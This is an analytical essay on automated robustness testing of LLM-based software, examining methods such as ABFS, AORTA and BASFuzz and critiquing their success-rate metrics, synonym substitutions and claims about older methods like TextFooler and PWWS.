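# Robustness Testing of LLM-Based Software: Why It Misses Failures and Produces Unnatural Test Cases

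## The parts of an automated robustness test

Robustness testing of LLM-based software checks whether the software behaves differently after a small change to its input that should make no difference. A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, how a given text continues. LLM-based software is any program that sends its users' text to an LLM and acts on the output. ChatGPT is the best-known example, and companies use similar software to sort news, screen comments and translate contracts. Writing enough test inputs by hand would take too long, so researchers have automated the work with a program that alters an input, sends it to the software and checks the output.

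Mingxuan Xiao and colleagues at Hohai University have published a series of such testing programs since 2023, and their usual illustration is a sentiment classifier for financial news. An investment firm wants to know whether the day's reports are good or bad for the companies it holds. Instead of training its own model, the firm writes a fixed instruction, the prompt, and attaches each news sentence to it. The papers call the sentence to be classified the example. *Assessing the Robustness of LLM-based NLP Software via Automated Testing* (Xiao, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), which presents the AORTA testing framework, includes a full prompt for classifying film reviews that would work for financial news with a few words changed. It gives the model the role of a text classifier, describes the task, and asks for a confidence score for every label to three decimal places, with no explanations.

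*RITFIS* (Xiao, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) illustrates its method with the sentence "Net sales in 2007 are expected to be 10% up on 2006", which a human reader would call positive. In a test, this sentence and the prompt form the seed input. The testing program first sends the seed input unaltered; each such call to the software is a query. Suppose the answer is "positive" with a confidence of 0.95. The program then replaces "expected" with, say, "anticipated" and queries the software again. A rule called the test oracle compares the new answer with the expected one. If the software still answers "positive", the program has found no failure yet, but a drop in confidence to 0.88 would suggest trying other changes to "expected". If the answer is now "negative", the oracle records a failure. The altered input and the expected output form the test case.

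(The papers call the alteration a "perturbation" and the software under test, or the model inside it, the "threat model". The second term is an odd one, since in security work a threat model is normally a description of the attacker.)

The verdict is reliable only if the alteration didn't change the correct answer. In the AORTA paper, Xiao and colleagues describe a financial text that ChatGPT classified as negative with 91% confidence. After they changed "want" to "hope" and "debates" to "discussions", ChatGPT classified it as positive with 96% confidence. This is a valid failure because the meaning hardly changed, so the correct answer was still "negative".

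Xiao, Xiao and colleagues (2025) open *ABFS* with a less convincing case. ChatGPT classifies a report of a rise in global stock markets, "boosting investor optimism about economic prospects", as positive with 95% confidence. When they change "boosting" to "dampening", among other things, it classifies the text as negative with 70% confidence, and they count this as a misclassification. But dampened optimism is worse news than boosted optimism, and a human analyst might well have given the same answer. This looks like a false alarm, a counted failure in which the software did nothing wrong. An oracle that only compares labels returns the same verdict here as in the more convincing case.

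An oracle can also work without human labels. *Search-based Selection of Metamorphic Relations for Optimized Robustness Testing* (2025) describes a sentiment test in which the model answers "Positive" for the original text and "Negative" for the altered text. The mismatch alone counts as a failure. This test uses a metamorphic relation, a rule that states how two outputs must relate when their inputs differ in a known way. *LLMORPH* (2026) presents a tool with 36 metamorphic relations that runs on unlabelled inputs. Such tests expose an inconsistency but do not show which of the two answers was wrong.

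### The test as a search

A testing program usually has to try many alterations before one of them changes the answer, and there are a great many to try. ABFS keeps up to 25 synonyms for each word. A sentence with just five replaceable words then has as many as 26 to the fifth power, or nearly 12 million, possible versions, counting the original. Nobody can afford that many queries, so the papers treat the test as a search problem. Write P for the prompt, x for the example, I = [P; x] for the seed input that joins them, and F for the software. The problem is then to find

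$$\min_{I' \in C(I)} \Delta(I, I') \quad \text{subject to} \quad F(I') \neq F(I)$$

Here I′ is an altered input, Δ measures how far it departs from the seed input, and C(I) is the set of altered inputs that the constraints allow. The goal is to find the smallest permitted alteration that changes the output. ABFS measures Δ by the change rate, which is the share of words altered. Its constraints cap that share and forbid changes to stop words, the frequent function words such as "of" and "is".

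The condition on the right is a plain yes or no, which gives a search nothing to follow. A program that has tried fifty synonyms without changing the label would have no idea whether it was getting warmer. The methods therefore steer by a second quantity, the confidence that the software reports for the correct label y:

$$\min_{\delta \in C} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \; L\big[F([P; x] + \delta),\, y\big]$$

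L is that confidence, δ is the alteration, and the average runs over the data set. Each alteration that lowers L brings the answer closer to changing. (In the RITFIS paper Xiao and colleagues print this as a maximum while describing L as a confidence, which would send the search the wrong way; the AORTA and ABFS papers have the minimum.)

The two formulas define slightly different goals. The first requires the smallest alteration, but the published ABFS algorithm stops as soon as it finds an altered text that changes the label, and does not try to shrink the alteration afterwards. The size of the alteration depends on the cap and on the order in which the program tries the words.

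In RITFIS, Xiao and colleagues divide a robustness test into four modules, following TextAttack, a toolkit for attacking language models that Morris and colleagues released in 2020. The goal function defines what counts as a failure. The perturbation module alters the seed input, such as by swapping synonyms, deleting characters, or translating a sentence into another language and back. The constraints reject alterations that stray too far from the seed input, and the search method determines which alterations to try next. A tester can replace any one module and keep the other three, which makes it easy to run an old method on new software.

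To score a method, the papers use the success rate:

$$\text{success rate} = \frac{N_{suc}}{N} \times 100\%$$

N is the number of seed inputs, 1,000 in each ABFS experiment, and N_suc is the number for which the method produced a counted failure. "Success" here means finding a failure in the software, so a method that scores 90% produced a counted failure for 900 of 1,000 seed inputs. This does not mean that the software would fail on 90% of ordinary users' messages, because the testing program may have tried hundreds of versions of each sentence, and one failure among them is enough. False alarms also count as successes, because the formula includes no check on whether the expected output was still correct.

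### The two complaints

In their March 2025 ABFS paper, Xiao and colleagues make two complaints about existing methods. The first is low effectiveness, because tests that easily broke older software find far fewer failures in LLM-based software. For example, they report that TextFooler, an older method, had a success rate on news texts of 88.5% against the earlier model BERT and about 38% against Llama2-70b. They argue that failures missed in testing come to light after release, when repairs cost more and the software may already be influencing financial decisions.

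Xiao and colleagues also object that many test cases are unnatural, meaning that a real user could not plausibly have written them. These cases contain deleted characters, stray symbols or ill-fitting synonyms. Real users vary their wording and grammar in milder ways, so a failure on mangled text may give a developer little idea of the failures customers will encounter. They estimate naturalness from the change rate and from perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is according to a language model. They concede that their own opening example uses deleted characters and inserted symbols, which they think defeat the purpose of a robustness test.

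The first complaint rests on a low success rate, which may mean that the test is weak or that the software is robust. The AORTA paper, by the same group, accepts that LLMs tolerate small changes better than older models do because they were trained on large and varied collections of text. The drop from 88.5% to 38% could therefore partly reflect more robust software. Better evidence of a weak test would be a second method that finds valid failures on the same seed inputs where the first found none.

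Addressing one complaint can also make the other worse. Loosening the constraints can only enlarge the set C(I), so it keeps every existing failure and may add new ones. With enough queries, a tester can therefore raise the success rate by accepting less natural test cases. A method addresses both complaints only if it finds more failures under constraints that are at least as strict.

### From BERT to BASFuzz

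The older methods were developed when the model under test was typically BERT, a Google language model that developers trained further for a single task such as classification. Ribeiro and colleagues built CheckList around a list of linguistic capabilities, with several types of test for each. PWWS, which Ren and colleagues published in 2019, replaces words with synonyms, starting with the words that matter most to the classification. Jin and colleagues' TextFooler, from 2020, finds those words by deleting each word in turn, then checks that each replacement is close in meaning.

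Such methods were criticized before they were used on LLMs. *LEAP* (Xiao, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) reported that they were weak at finding errors in software built on BERT, with success rates between 0% and 24.6%. That range is hard to reconcile with the 88.5% reported for TextFooler on BERT in the ABFS paper, unless the set-ups differed greatly.

In February 2024, RITFIS adapted 17 of the older methods to LLM-based software. Xiao and colleagues ran five of them against Llama-2-70b and found that the methods still exposed failures, though fewer in data sets with longer texts. AORTA has the same four modules and adds a new method, adaptive beam search, to the 17. ABFS instead uses best-first search, another way of deciding which altered text to develop next.

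Xiao, Xiao and colleagues moved on to machine translation in *BASFuzz* (September 2025). Translation has no fixed set of labels to compare, so their program scores how closely the output matches a reference text. In their opening example, a contract clause permits a party to terminate, but after slight changes to the input, the software translated it as requiring the party to terminate. This error matters more than most changed labels because someone could lose a contract over it.

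The group's papers claim to be first more often than is justified. The RITFIS paper claims the first framework for testing the robustness of LLM-based software to natural-language inputs, and the AORTA paper claims the first automated framework for much the same purpose. The ABFS paper describes its method as the first to treat prompt and example as one unit, but the RITFIS goal function had covered both a year earlier. The papers differ mostly in their search method and, with BASFuzz, in the task. The ABFS experiments used models with 7 to 70 billion parameters from 2023 and early 2024, well behind those in use in 2026, so their success rates are a poor guide to current software.

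Search is still central to more recent work. *STELLAR* (2026) introduces a framework that breaks inputs down into linguistic and semantic features and searches for combinations that make the software fail. In two case studies, the framework found more failing inputs than random search. *Search-based Selection of Metamorphic Relations for Optimized Robustness Testing* uses search to choose which metamorphic relations to run, because running the full set on an LLM is expensive.

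### What counts as robust

A robustness test checks whether the software still gets an ordinary task right after a small change. It differs from jailbreak testing, in which the tester tries to make a model do something its developers have forbidden, such as producing unethical content.

The AORTA, ABFS and BASFuzz papers all take their definition of robustness from the IEEE, a professional body of engineers that publishes software standards. In the BASFuzz paper, Xiao and colleagues quote the definition as the degree to which a system "performs specified functions under specified conditions for a specified period of time". They cite the 2017 software engineering vocabulary that the IEEE issues jointly with the international standards bodies ISO and IEC.

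The quotation appears to define reliability rather than robustness. ISO/IEC 25010, the international quality model for software, defines reliability in these words, and the "period of time" fits because reliable software keeps working. The usual IEEE definition of robustness is the degree to which a system or component can function correctly in the presence of invalid inputs or stressful environmental conditions.

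The complaint about unnatural test cases depends on which definition of robustness is used. If robustness means performing under specified conditions, a headline full of stray symbols falls outside the test unless somebody specified that the software must cope with it, and a failure proves little. Testers should send such headlines if robustness means coping with invalid inputs. The ABFS paper contains both ideas. Xiao and colleagues write that robustness testing should ensure that software handles "edge cases and abnormal inputs", but they also fault deleted characters and inserted symbols as contrary to its purpose.

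Under their working definition, which is different again, software is less robust the further its accuracy falls on altered inputs compared with the original ones. This is easy to compute, but it doesn't specify which alterations to include. Typing errors clearly belong, since real users make them every day, but inputs that no user would write are disputed. A developer who follows the reliability wording can leave them out, while the IEEE's wording for robustness gives a reason to include them. Under the IEEE's wording, an unnatural test case is not defective in itself, provided the correct answer is still clear.

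## How many failures existing methods find

The complaint that existing methods find too few failures is based on success rates, and most published rates come from one experimental design. In the ABFS paper, Xiao and colleagues tested their own method and five older ones in 15 settings, pairing each of five open models with each of three data sets. They drew 1,000 texts at random for each setting, ran every experiment three times and averaged the results.

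The software under test had to classify the texts. Financial Phrasebank consists of sentences from news reports about companies listed in Helsinki, which 16 people with a background in finance labelled by sentiment. AG's News has news items on four topics: world affairs, sports, business, and science and technology. MR has snippets of film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, each positive or negative. The models were Mistral-7B, Llama-2-13B, InternLM2-20B, Yi-34B and Llama-2-70B, where the number before the "B" is the size in billions of parameters.

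The older methods that Xiao and colleagues tested included CheckList, PWWS and TextFooler. They also included StressTest, which Naik and colleagues built on fixed rules, distracting statements and random noise, and TextBugger, by Li and colleagues, which ranks words by importance and then chooses how to alter each one. Xiao and colleagues also tried methods that use genetic algorithms or particle swarms, but dropped them because a single test case took more than 500 minutes. The comparison therefore excludes these slower methods, which might find more failures but would take too long for most developers to use.

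In the AORTA paper, Xiao and colleagues tested another of their methods, adaptive beam search, in the same 15 settings. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over the five models using the two papers' results for each setting.

| Method | Financial Phrasebank | AG's News | MR | All 15 settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StressTest | 42.5 | 13.5 | 24.0 | 26.7 |
| CheckList | 50.8 | 19.7 | 28.7 | 33.1 |
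| TextBugger | 75.8 | 49.5 | 60.2 | 61.8 |
| TextFooler | 80.0 | 51.9 | 64.8 | 65.5 |
| PWWS | 79.4 | 54.9 | 70.3 | 68.2 |
| ABFS | 85.2 | 63.5 | 73.7 | 74.1 |
| Adaptive beam search | 86.4 | 78.2 | 79.7 | 81.5 |

The older methods differ so much that generalizing about them is not very useful. StressTest and CheckList find few failures except on financial texts. The other three come much closer to ABFS, with PWWS only six points behind.

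The abstract of the ABFS paper gives a different impression. It compares a rate of 98.1% for ABFS with 13.3% for StressTest on Llama-2-13B. Those figures come from the film reviews, the setting with the widest gap between the two methods. PWWS scored 89.1% in the same setting.

ABFS's lead over the older methods is also uneven. It beats the best of them by more than five percentage points in only four of the 15 settings, and three of those four involve Llama-2-13B. An older method does better than ABFS in four settings, including all three with Llama-2-70B, the largest model. Xiao and colleagues give no error ranges, but a rate near 50% measured on 1,000 inputs can be off by about three points either way by chance. Several of the differences, in both directions, are smaller than that.

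Some of the averages in the two papers don't match their own tables. For ABFS, the text reports means of 74.4% overall and 64.3% on AG's News, but the table gives 74.1% and 63.5%. A single AG's News entry printed about 4.2 points too low would explain both gaps. For adaptive beam search, Xiao and colleagues report an average of 86.1%, but their table gives 81.5%. They also report a mean of 70.9% for StressTest on Financial Phrasebank, but the five rates in the table average 42.5%. Dividing the sum of those rates by three instead of five gives 70.9%.

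It is also unclear from the table why PWWS counts as the method to beat. Adaptive beam search has a higher success rate than ABFS in nine of the 15 settings, but the ABFS comparison omits it. However, adaptive beam search sometimes achieves this by changing many more words.

### How well the results repeat

All 75 success rates for the five older methods agree to the third decimal in the AORTA and ABFS papers, so the ABFS paper almost certainly reuses the AORTA runs. The two papers therefore do not independently confirm that the older methods fall short.

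The RITFIS paper is a better check because Xiao and colleagues ran the same five methods on Llama-2-70B. Their results differ from those in the later papers. TextFooler's success rate on the financial texts was 65.2% in RITFIS and 88.9% in the later papers. PWWS's rate on the film reviews was higher in RITFIS, at 74.1% compared with 51.0% later. TextBugger's rate on the same reviews differs by 24 points.

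The ABFS and RITFIS papers test the same methods on nominally the same model and the same kinds of text, and they come largely from the same research group. The prompt or the model version may have differed, since the ABFS paper specifies the chat version of Llama-2-70B and the RITFIS paper just names the model. Whatever the cause, changing the set-up moved the success rate by more than 20 points in several cases, so a six-point lead in one set-up is weak evidence that a method is generally better.

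The broad ranking is the same in RITFIS. PWWS again had the highest mean rate, at 64.0%, and StressTest had the lowest rate on every data set, falling to 4.2% on AG's News.

RITFIS and AORTA both attribute the poor results on AG's News to the length of its texts, but length can't be the whole explanation. In the AORTA paper, Xiao and colleagues report an average of 47 words for AG's News and 25 for Financial Phrasebank, and every method in the table does worse on AG's News. But every method also does worse on the film reviews than on Financial Phrasebank, even though the reviews are the shortest of the three.

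The task probably affects the rates as well. A report on a football match usually names the teams, the players and the score, so a model can still recognise it as sport after a tester has replaced two or three words. The sentiment of a sentence, however, may depend on a single verb. If so, the low rates on AG's News partly reflect the topic classification task and may not hold for other tasks.

### The drop from BERT

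Xiao and colleagues rely on TextFooler's results for their claim that older methods are much less effective on LLMs. They report that its score fell from 88.5% on BERT to 38.4% on Llama-2-70B for AG's News, and from 87.5% to 49.0% for MR.

The choice of model makes the drop look larger than it usually is. TextFooler's 38.4% on AG's News is the lowest of its results across five models, and it scored 73.5% with Yi-34B. On MR, it scored 83.6% with InternLM2-20B, only four points below the BERT figure. The average drop across the five models is still substantial, at 37 points for AG's News and 23 points for MR.

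On the financial texts, TextFooler had a success rate of 88.9% against the same model that Xiao and colleagues use to illustrate the decline. They give no BERT figure for that data set, so it is unclear whether this was a drop. A decline is not clear for PWWS either. They report a success rate of up to 80.3% on older models, and PWWS exceeds that in five of the 15 LLM settings.

BERT isn't among the five models in the ABFS experiments, so the BERT figures presumably come from another set-up. If so, the two sets of results differ in several ways. Developers trained BERT on labelled examples of the task, whereas the LLMs in these tests only received an instruction. BERT also computes a probability for each label, while the LLMs wrote a confidence score as text, which may be a poorer guide for the search.

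The baseline success rate for BERT-based software is also uncertain. *LEAP* reported 24.6% or less, and most of the success rates on LLMs are higher than that. TextFooler's success rates on topic classification were probably higher with BERT than with most of these LLMs, but the evidence doesn't support a general collapse in success rates.

### What the percentage is a share of

Success rates from different papers can be compared only if the denominator of each is known. Suppose a tester has 1,000 labelled texts and the software classifies 600 of them correctly when they are unaltered. The other 400 are already misclassified, so there is no correct answer to overturn. If the testing program finds failures for 480 of the 600, the success rate is 48% of all the texts or 80% of those the software originally classified correctly.

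In the AORTA paper, Xiao and colleagues give the formula with N = 1,000 but say they leave out inputs that the model misclassifies at the start. In the example, they would report 80%. A success rate of 90% therefore means 900 failures only if the software answered all 1,000 inputs correctly beforehand.

The RITFIS and ABFS papers also give N = 1,000 but don't mention skipped inputs. Taken literally, their definition would make the rate 48%. But the ABFS paper reports the same rates for the older methods as the AORTA paper does, so at least those rates must follow the AORTA rule.

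The decimals also suggest that the reported rates aren't percentages of all 1,000 inputs. Three runs of 1,000 inputs give 3,000 results, so an average over them has to be a multiple of one thirtieth of a percentage point. ABFS's best film-review result is 98.064%, but the closest possible values are 98.033% and 98.067%. In the RITFIS paper, Xiao and colleagues give TextFooler's rate on MR as 63.856%, which doesn't fit 1,000 inputs either, whether they ran the test once or three times. The most likely explanation is that all three papers divide by the number of inputs the model had answered correctly.

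That is a sensible choice, since a test of robustness should start from answers that were right. The trouble is that the results tables omit how many there were. Without that number a reader can't convert one kind of rate into the other, and the choice can reverse the order of two programs. In this invented example, program A is the one from above and program B starts with more correct answers:

| | Program A | Program B |
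|---|---|---|
| Correct before the test, out of 1,000 | 600 | 900 |
| Failures found among these | 480 | 540 |
| Failures as a share of all inputs | 48% | 54% |
| Failures as a share of correct answers | 80% | 60% |
| Correct and never overturned, as a share of all inputs | 12% | 36% |

If the tester divides failures by all inputs, B looks less robust than A because it had more correct answers to lose, but dividing by correct answers reverses the ranking. The last row is the most useful for a developer choosing between the two because it combines ordinary accuracy with robustness. B withstands the test on three times as many inputs as A.

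Some researchers report only the accuracy that remains after the test. Subtracting it from 100% also gives a high figure, because it counts the program's initial mistakes as successes of the testing method. For program A, the result is 88%. Xiao and colleagues don't explain how they calculated the BERT figures of 88.5% and 87.5%, so these could have been calculated differently from the LLM figures next to them.

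The denominator matters less when two methods test the same model on the same texts, because it is then the same for both rates. The comparison of ABFS with PWWS therefore still holds. Comparisons between models are less reliable. A model that gets only the easy texts right is tested on an easier set than a model that also gets the hard ones right, so it may look more robust than it is.

### Sturdy software or a weak test

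Even with a clear denominator, a success rate of 40% may mean either that the software withstands small changes to the other 60% of the inputs or that the testing method missed failures there. In the first case, a perfect method would also score 40%, and the developer can release the program. In the second, the developer needs a better test.

One way to tell the two cases apart is to run several methods on the same inputs and pool what they find. Let S₁ to Sₖ be the sets of seed inputs for which each of k methods finds a failure. The share of known failures that method m finds is then

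$$\text{share}_m = \frac{|S_m|}{|S_1 \cup S_2 \cup \dots \cup S_k|}$$

Suppose a method finds failures for 300 of 1,000 correctly answered inputs. If all the other methods together raise the total to only 330, the method has found 91% of the known failures, and its low success rate is mostly due to the software being robust. If they raise the total to 900, the method has found a third of the known failures and is a weak test.

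All methods that contribute to the pool need the same seed inputs and the same limits on what they may change, or a method could enlarge the pool by mangling the text. Someone also has to remove the false alarms before the failures are pooled. Otherwise, a careless method's false alarms count as failures that the careful methods missed, which makes the careful methods look weak.

Neither the AORTA paper nor the ABFS paper reports how much the failures found by different methods overlap. Their success rates still set some limits, because the methods together must have found at least as many failures as the best one found alone. On AG's News with Yi-34B, StressTest found failures for 4.7% of the inputs and ABFS for 77.3%. If both received the same texts, StressTest found at most 6% of the known failures, so its low rate there is due to the test missing failures, unless most of ABFS's failures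 are false alarms. This isn't surprising, since Xiao and colleagues found in RITFIS that StressTest uses about three queries for each failure it finds, while PWWS uses several hundred.

The rates are much less informative for the stronger methods, because they don't show how much the failures found by different methods overlap. On MR with Llama-2-70B, PWWS had a success rate of 51.0% and ABFS had one of 49.9%. If the two methods found nearly the same failures, the pool contains about half of the inputs. If they found almost entirely different ones, nearly every input has a known failure and each method misses about half of them.

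In both papers, Xiao and colleagues argue that the additional errors their method finds are subtle ones that other methods overlook. A higher rate on the same inputs proves that some are new, but it doesn't show how many failures the older methods found that the new one missed. A developer needs to know this to decide whether to run one method or two. The group has put its data and code online, so anyone could calculate the overlap if the files record which seed inputs failed.

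The most striking example of weak testing is AG's News with Mistral-7B. In the AORTA paper, Xiao and colleagues report a score of 98.1% for adaptive beam search on this task. The five older methods scored between 31.8% and 44.2%, and ABFS scored 43.4%, so someone using only those six methods would probably conclude that the model is fairly robust. If the 98.1% figure is right, PWWS found at most 45% of the known failures.

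There are reasons to be careful with this result. Adaptive beam search changed 9.1% of the words on average, compared with 0.8% for ABFS, and its texts had more than twice the perplexity. It may therefore have found failures that a stricter test would rightly exclude. Xiao and colleagues attribute the poor text quality to unstable confidence scores from the smaller models. The printed figure of 98.064% is also identical to one in the ABFS paper for a different method on a different model and data set, which may be a coincidence or a copying error.

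Pooling still leaves out any failure that every method misses. The technique biologists use to estimate fish populations can also estimate the total number of failures. Suppose method A finds 300 failures and method B finds 350, including 250 that A also found. A has then found 71% of B's failures. If A finds the same share of all failures, there are about 420 in total, 20 more than the 400 in the pool.

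This only works if the two methods miss different failures for different reasons. PWWS, ABFS and adaptive beam search all replace words with synonyms, so they miss some of the same failures, such as those that only appear when the user rearranges a sentence. These shared misses would make the estimate of 420 too low. A pool is more informative if it includes methods that alter the text in different ways.

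Another approach is to run the same test cases on different software. In the ABFS paper, Xiao and colleagues took the test cases that had made Llama-2-70B fail and ran them on Llama-2-13B, then did the reverse. Depending on the data set, 77% to 87% of ABFS's test cases from the larger model also made the smaller one fail, and 61% to 82% of those from the smaller model made the larger one fail. The three older methods they included show the same pattern on all three data sets.

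This is decent evidence that the larger Llama model is more robust, because the search can't adapt to the second model. But if Llama-2-13B misclassifies a text even without the alteration, the transferred test case appears to break it although the alteration did nothing. Xiao and colleagues don't explain how they handled such texts in the ABFS transfers, and the smaller model probably misclassifies more unaltered texts.

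Across model families, however, size doesn't reliably predict the success rate. On AG's News, ABFS had its lowest success rate on Mistral-7B, the smallest of the five models, and its highest on Yi-34B. On the film reviews, its success rate ranged from 49.9% to 98.1% across models. That 48-point range is much larger than the average six-point gap between ABFS and PWWS, which suggests that success rates depend heavily on the model being tested. Some of the variation may also come from how useful each model's reported confidence is.

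### Translation

The BASFuzz paper by Xiao and colleagues also gives evidence of weak tests in translation. They compared BASFuzz with six existing methods on five models and three translation data sets. They counted a failure when the BLEU score, which measures how many word sequences a translation shares with a reference translation, fell below a set threshold.

According to the abstract, BASFuzz achieved a testing effectiveness of 90.3% on six data sets covering both text understanding and text generation. On Llama-3-70B, it reached 89.1%, while VFA, one of the six comparison methods, reached 58.0%. Xiao and colleagues also tried methods designed for classification, apparently including their own earlier ones, and found that the methods' effectiveness fell by 14% to 85% on text generation tasks.

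VFA found no failure on 42% of the inputs, while BASFuzz found none on 11%. A developer who had only VFA's result might have concluded that the software withstands small changes on that 42%. If both methods received the same inputs and their counted failures are valid, VFA found at most 65% of the known failures.

The translation rates aren't comparable with those for classification, though. A label is either right or wrong, but a translation fails when its BLEU score falls below a chosen threshold, and a stricter threshold produces more failures for every method. Some translations will also score close to the threshold before the tester changes a word, so even a trivial drop can count as a failure. A fair comparison would report the scores before the test and show how the ranking of methods changes with the threshold.

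### Newer software

Llama-3-70B, from 2024, is not much newer than the models in the ABFS comparison, so the BASFuzz rates are hardly a better guide to current software. Newer models may be more robust, which would lower every method's success rate. But without a pool of known failures to compare against, a lower rate could mean either that the models fail less often or that the methods miss more failures.

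*STELLAR* (2026) covers software closer to what companies now sell. Its first case study tests public and proprietary LLMs with safety-critical and malicious questions. The second tests a car-industry assistant that looks up places to visit and recommends them to the driver. STELLAR found more failing inputs than the methods it was compared with in both studies, so better searching still helps find failures in conversational software.

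STELLAR also found more categories of failure than the other methods. The number of categories matters because a success rate counts only inputs, and 400 failing inputs may all come from one flaw, such as a model misreading a particular verb. A method with a lower success rate that exposes ten separate flaws would give the developer more to fix.

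## How test inputs are altered and what that leaves out

The flaws a test exposes depend on how it alters the text. A program that only swaps synonyms can't show whether the software handles typing errors. For example, a financial analyst would call the invented headline "The company's share price rose as its losses declined" positive. A tester can misspell words in it, add text to it, replace words or have an LLM rewrite it.

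Misspellings imitate hasty typing. LLMs process text as tokens, which are common words or fragments of words, and a misspelling such as "rsoe" for "rose" replaces a familiar token with several unusual ones. The model then receives quite a different sequence, even though a human reader hardly notices the change. Character edits can expose this weakness, but they don't test how the software handles a paraphrase, because they keep the same wording and grammar. They also sometimes create a different word by accident, as when deleting the first letter of "share" leaves "hare".

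Some tests add irrelevant text to an input to check whether it distracts the software. Part of StressTest appends statements with no content, such as "and true is true". The original sentence stays intact, so the correct answer rarely changes and a failure is easy to interpret, but hardly any user would end a headline that way. Emoji are a more natural addition, and *An LLM Can Fool Itself* (Xu, 2024) found that a simple emoji could easily mislead GPT-3.5. That model is long out of date, but people still put emoji in their messages, and tests that only substitute words from a synonym dictionary would not include them.

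### Replacing words

ABFS, a method from Xiao and colleagues, builds the list of permitted replacements in three steps. It first tags each word with its part of speech, so that "rose" counts as a verb here and not as a flower. It then looks the word up in WordNet, a lexical database compiled by language experts, and collects the synonyms listed under each sense. Finally, it keeps the 25 synonyms most similar to the original word.

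The comparison uses word vectors, lists of numbers that represent how a word is used. Words with similar uses have vectors that point in similar directions, and the cosine of the angle between them serves as the score:

$$\text{sim}(w, s) = \frac{v_w \cdot v_s}{\|v_w\| \, \|v_s\|}$$

Here w is the original word, s is the candidate, and the v's are their vectors. The formula doesn't include the rest of the sentence, so a given pair of words gets the same score in every sentence. Working through the headline by hand with WordNet's entries shows what can result.

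| Original word | Candidate | Result | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| price | damage | The company's share damage rose as its losses declined | Wrong sense |
| rose | climb | The company's share price climb as its losses declined | Bad inflection |
| declined | worsen | The company's share price rose as its losses worsen | Near-opposite |

WordNet lists "damage" as a synonym for "price" because people ask "What's the damage?" when they want the bill. It stores verbs in their base form, and the steps that Xiao and colleagues describe don't include restoring the ending. "Worsen" is a fair synonym for "decline" when someone's health declines, but it reverses the meaning when losses decline. Ranking the synonyms by similarity and keeping the best 25 doesn't remove any of them, because WordNet has fewer than 25 for "price" and for "decline".

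WordNet does at least separate synonyms from direct opposites such as "wet" and "dry". It doesn't list "dampening" as a synonym for "boosting", so the steps above could not have produced the ABFS paper's opening example, which replaces one with the other.

Instead of using a dictionary, other methods replace a word with one of its nearest neighbours in GloVe, a set of word vectors computed from how often words occur together in a large collection of text. Opposites tend to appear in similar contexts, so they are often neighbours. If "maximum" becomes "minimum" in a programming task, a model that writes the program described will fail the test, which still expects the maximum. TextFooler avoids some of these swaps by using vectors adjusted to push opposites apart. *Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation* (2026) still uses GloVe, on the grounds that it yields contextually relevant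 paraphrases, but GloVe gives each word the same vector whatever the sentence.

The method in that paper replaces up to k words, each with one of its n nearest neighbours. In a 12-word task description with five neighbours per word, there are 60 ways to replace one word and 27,500 ways to replace three. The tester therefore has to rank the results by their distance from the original description.

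The ban on changing stop words limits ABFS further. BASFuzz has the same rule and uses the standard lists from NLTK, a language-processing library. The English list includes "not", "up" and "down", so the rule prevents some reversals of meaning. It also keeps the tests from finding failures that depend on changing a preposition. In the BASFuzz paper, Xiao and colleagues show the danger of small changes with the German phrases "unter Bedingungen" (under conditions) and "in Fällen" (in cases). Both "unter" and "in" are on NLTK's German list, so BASFuzz's filter would block the change of preposition.

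ABFS caps the share of altered words across the whole input, including the prompt, so much of the user's text can change without exceeding the cap. On Financial Phrasebank, ABFS changed about 1% of the words in its successful test cases. The sentences there average 25 words, so changing one word would already alter 4% of a sentence. The 1% figure is only possible if a typical input has about 100 words, most of them in the prompt. A cap of 10%, for example, would allow ten changes to such an input, all of which could fall within the 25-word sentence.

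Word replacement also never changes the structure of a text. It can't split a sentence, move bad news to the front or leave out something the writer thought obvious, all of which real users do.

### Synonyms compared with other edits

Xiao and colleagues tested how much the kind of edit matters by running ABFS on Llama-2-13B with four sets of permitted alterations. The table gives the success rates in percent.

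| Alteration | Financial Phrasebank | AG's News | MR |
|---|---|---|---|
| WordNet synonyms | 95.7 | 70.8 | 98.1 |
| GloVe neighbours | 93.4 | 68.2 | 77.4 |
| Random character edits | 58.9 | 66.1 | 24.8 |
| Random word edits | 11.2 | 5.1 | 1.5 |

Character edits do nearly as well as synonym substitutions on news topics but much worse on film reviews. A developer who tested only one task could misjudge which edits matter.

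The last row is odd because inserting, deleting or replacing words at random should disturb a text more than a synonym does, yet it exposed almost no failures. Xiao and colleagues attribute the better results of synonym replacement to WordNet's accurate and natural substitutions. Accurate synonyms would explain why a method produces fewer false alarms, but not why it changes more answers.

A likelier explanation is that ABFS can try every synonym on its list and build on the most damaging one, whereas the random edits may have offered far fewer options. The random word version may also have run out of things to try, since it used only 74 to 162 queries per success, compared with 365 to 442 for synonyms. Some synonyms probably changed the sentiment itself, as "worsen" does in the headline. The experiment can't separate these causes, and it covers only the model on which ABFS had its clearest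 lead over older methods.

### Altering the instruction as well

ABFS and BASFuzz alter the prompt and the example together. Xiao and colleagues argue that this is necessary because the LLM receives both as a single text. They cite Zverev and colleagues, who found that LLMs struggle to separate instructions from the data they apply to. If that is right, a change to the prompt and a change to the example could each be harmless alone but cause a failure together. A tester who altered one part at a time would miss that failure.

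The argument is plausible, but the ABFS experiments don't test it. No version alters only the prompt or only the example, so the results don't show how many failures required altering both.

Whether an altered prompt is realistic depends on the software. ChatGPT users write their own instructions and word them in many ways. In the investment firm's classifier, however, the prompt is fixed, so no user could send the altered version. Testing it may still help the firm choose a more robust wording before release, but those failures should be counted in a separate success rate.

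The greater risk is that the alteration changes the task. For example, one original prompt in *vicuna zeroshot*, a published list of altered prompts for the 2023 chat model Vicuna, was an instruction to assess a sentence and determine whether it was grammatically correct. BERT-Attack, a word-replacement method, changed this to "check the below verb and consider if it is grammatically complete". A model that followed the altered prompt exactly would be marked wrong on many answers, because the expected answers are still those for the original prompt.

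Wording matters a lot even without such damage. In the same list, Vicuna's accuracy on the grammar task was 27.1% with one properly written prompt and 9.6% with another. Guessing between the two labels would give higher accuracy, so Vicuna presumably often replied with something other than a label.

Label words need protection too. In PromptBench's *Prompt Attack*, a guide to a toolkit for altering prompts, the tester lists words that the program must not change, such as "positive" and "negative". Without such a list, a program could change "positive" in the instructions to "confident", which WordNet gives as a synonym, and then count the answer "confident" as a failure. The constraints described in the ABFS paper cover stop words and the share of changed words, but not labels.

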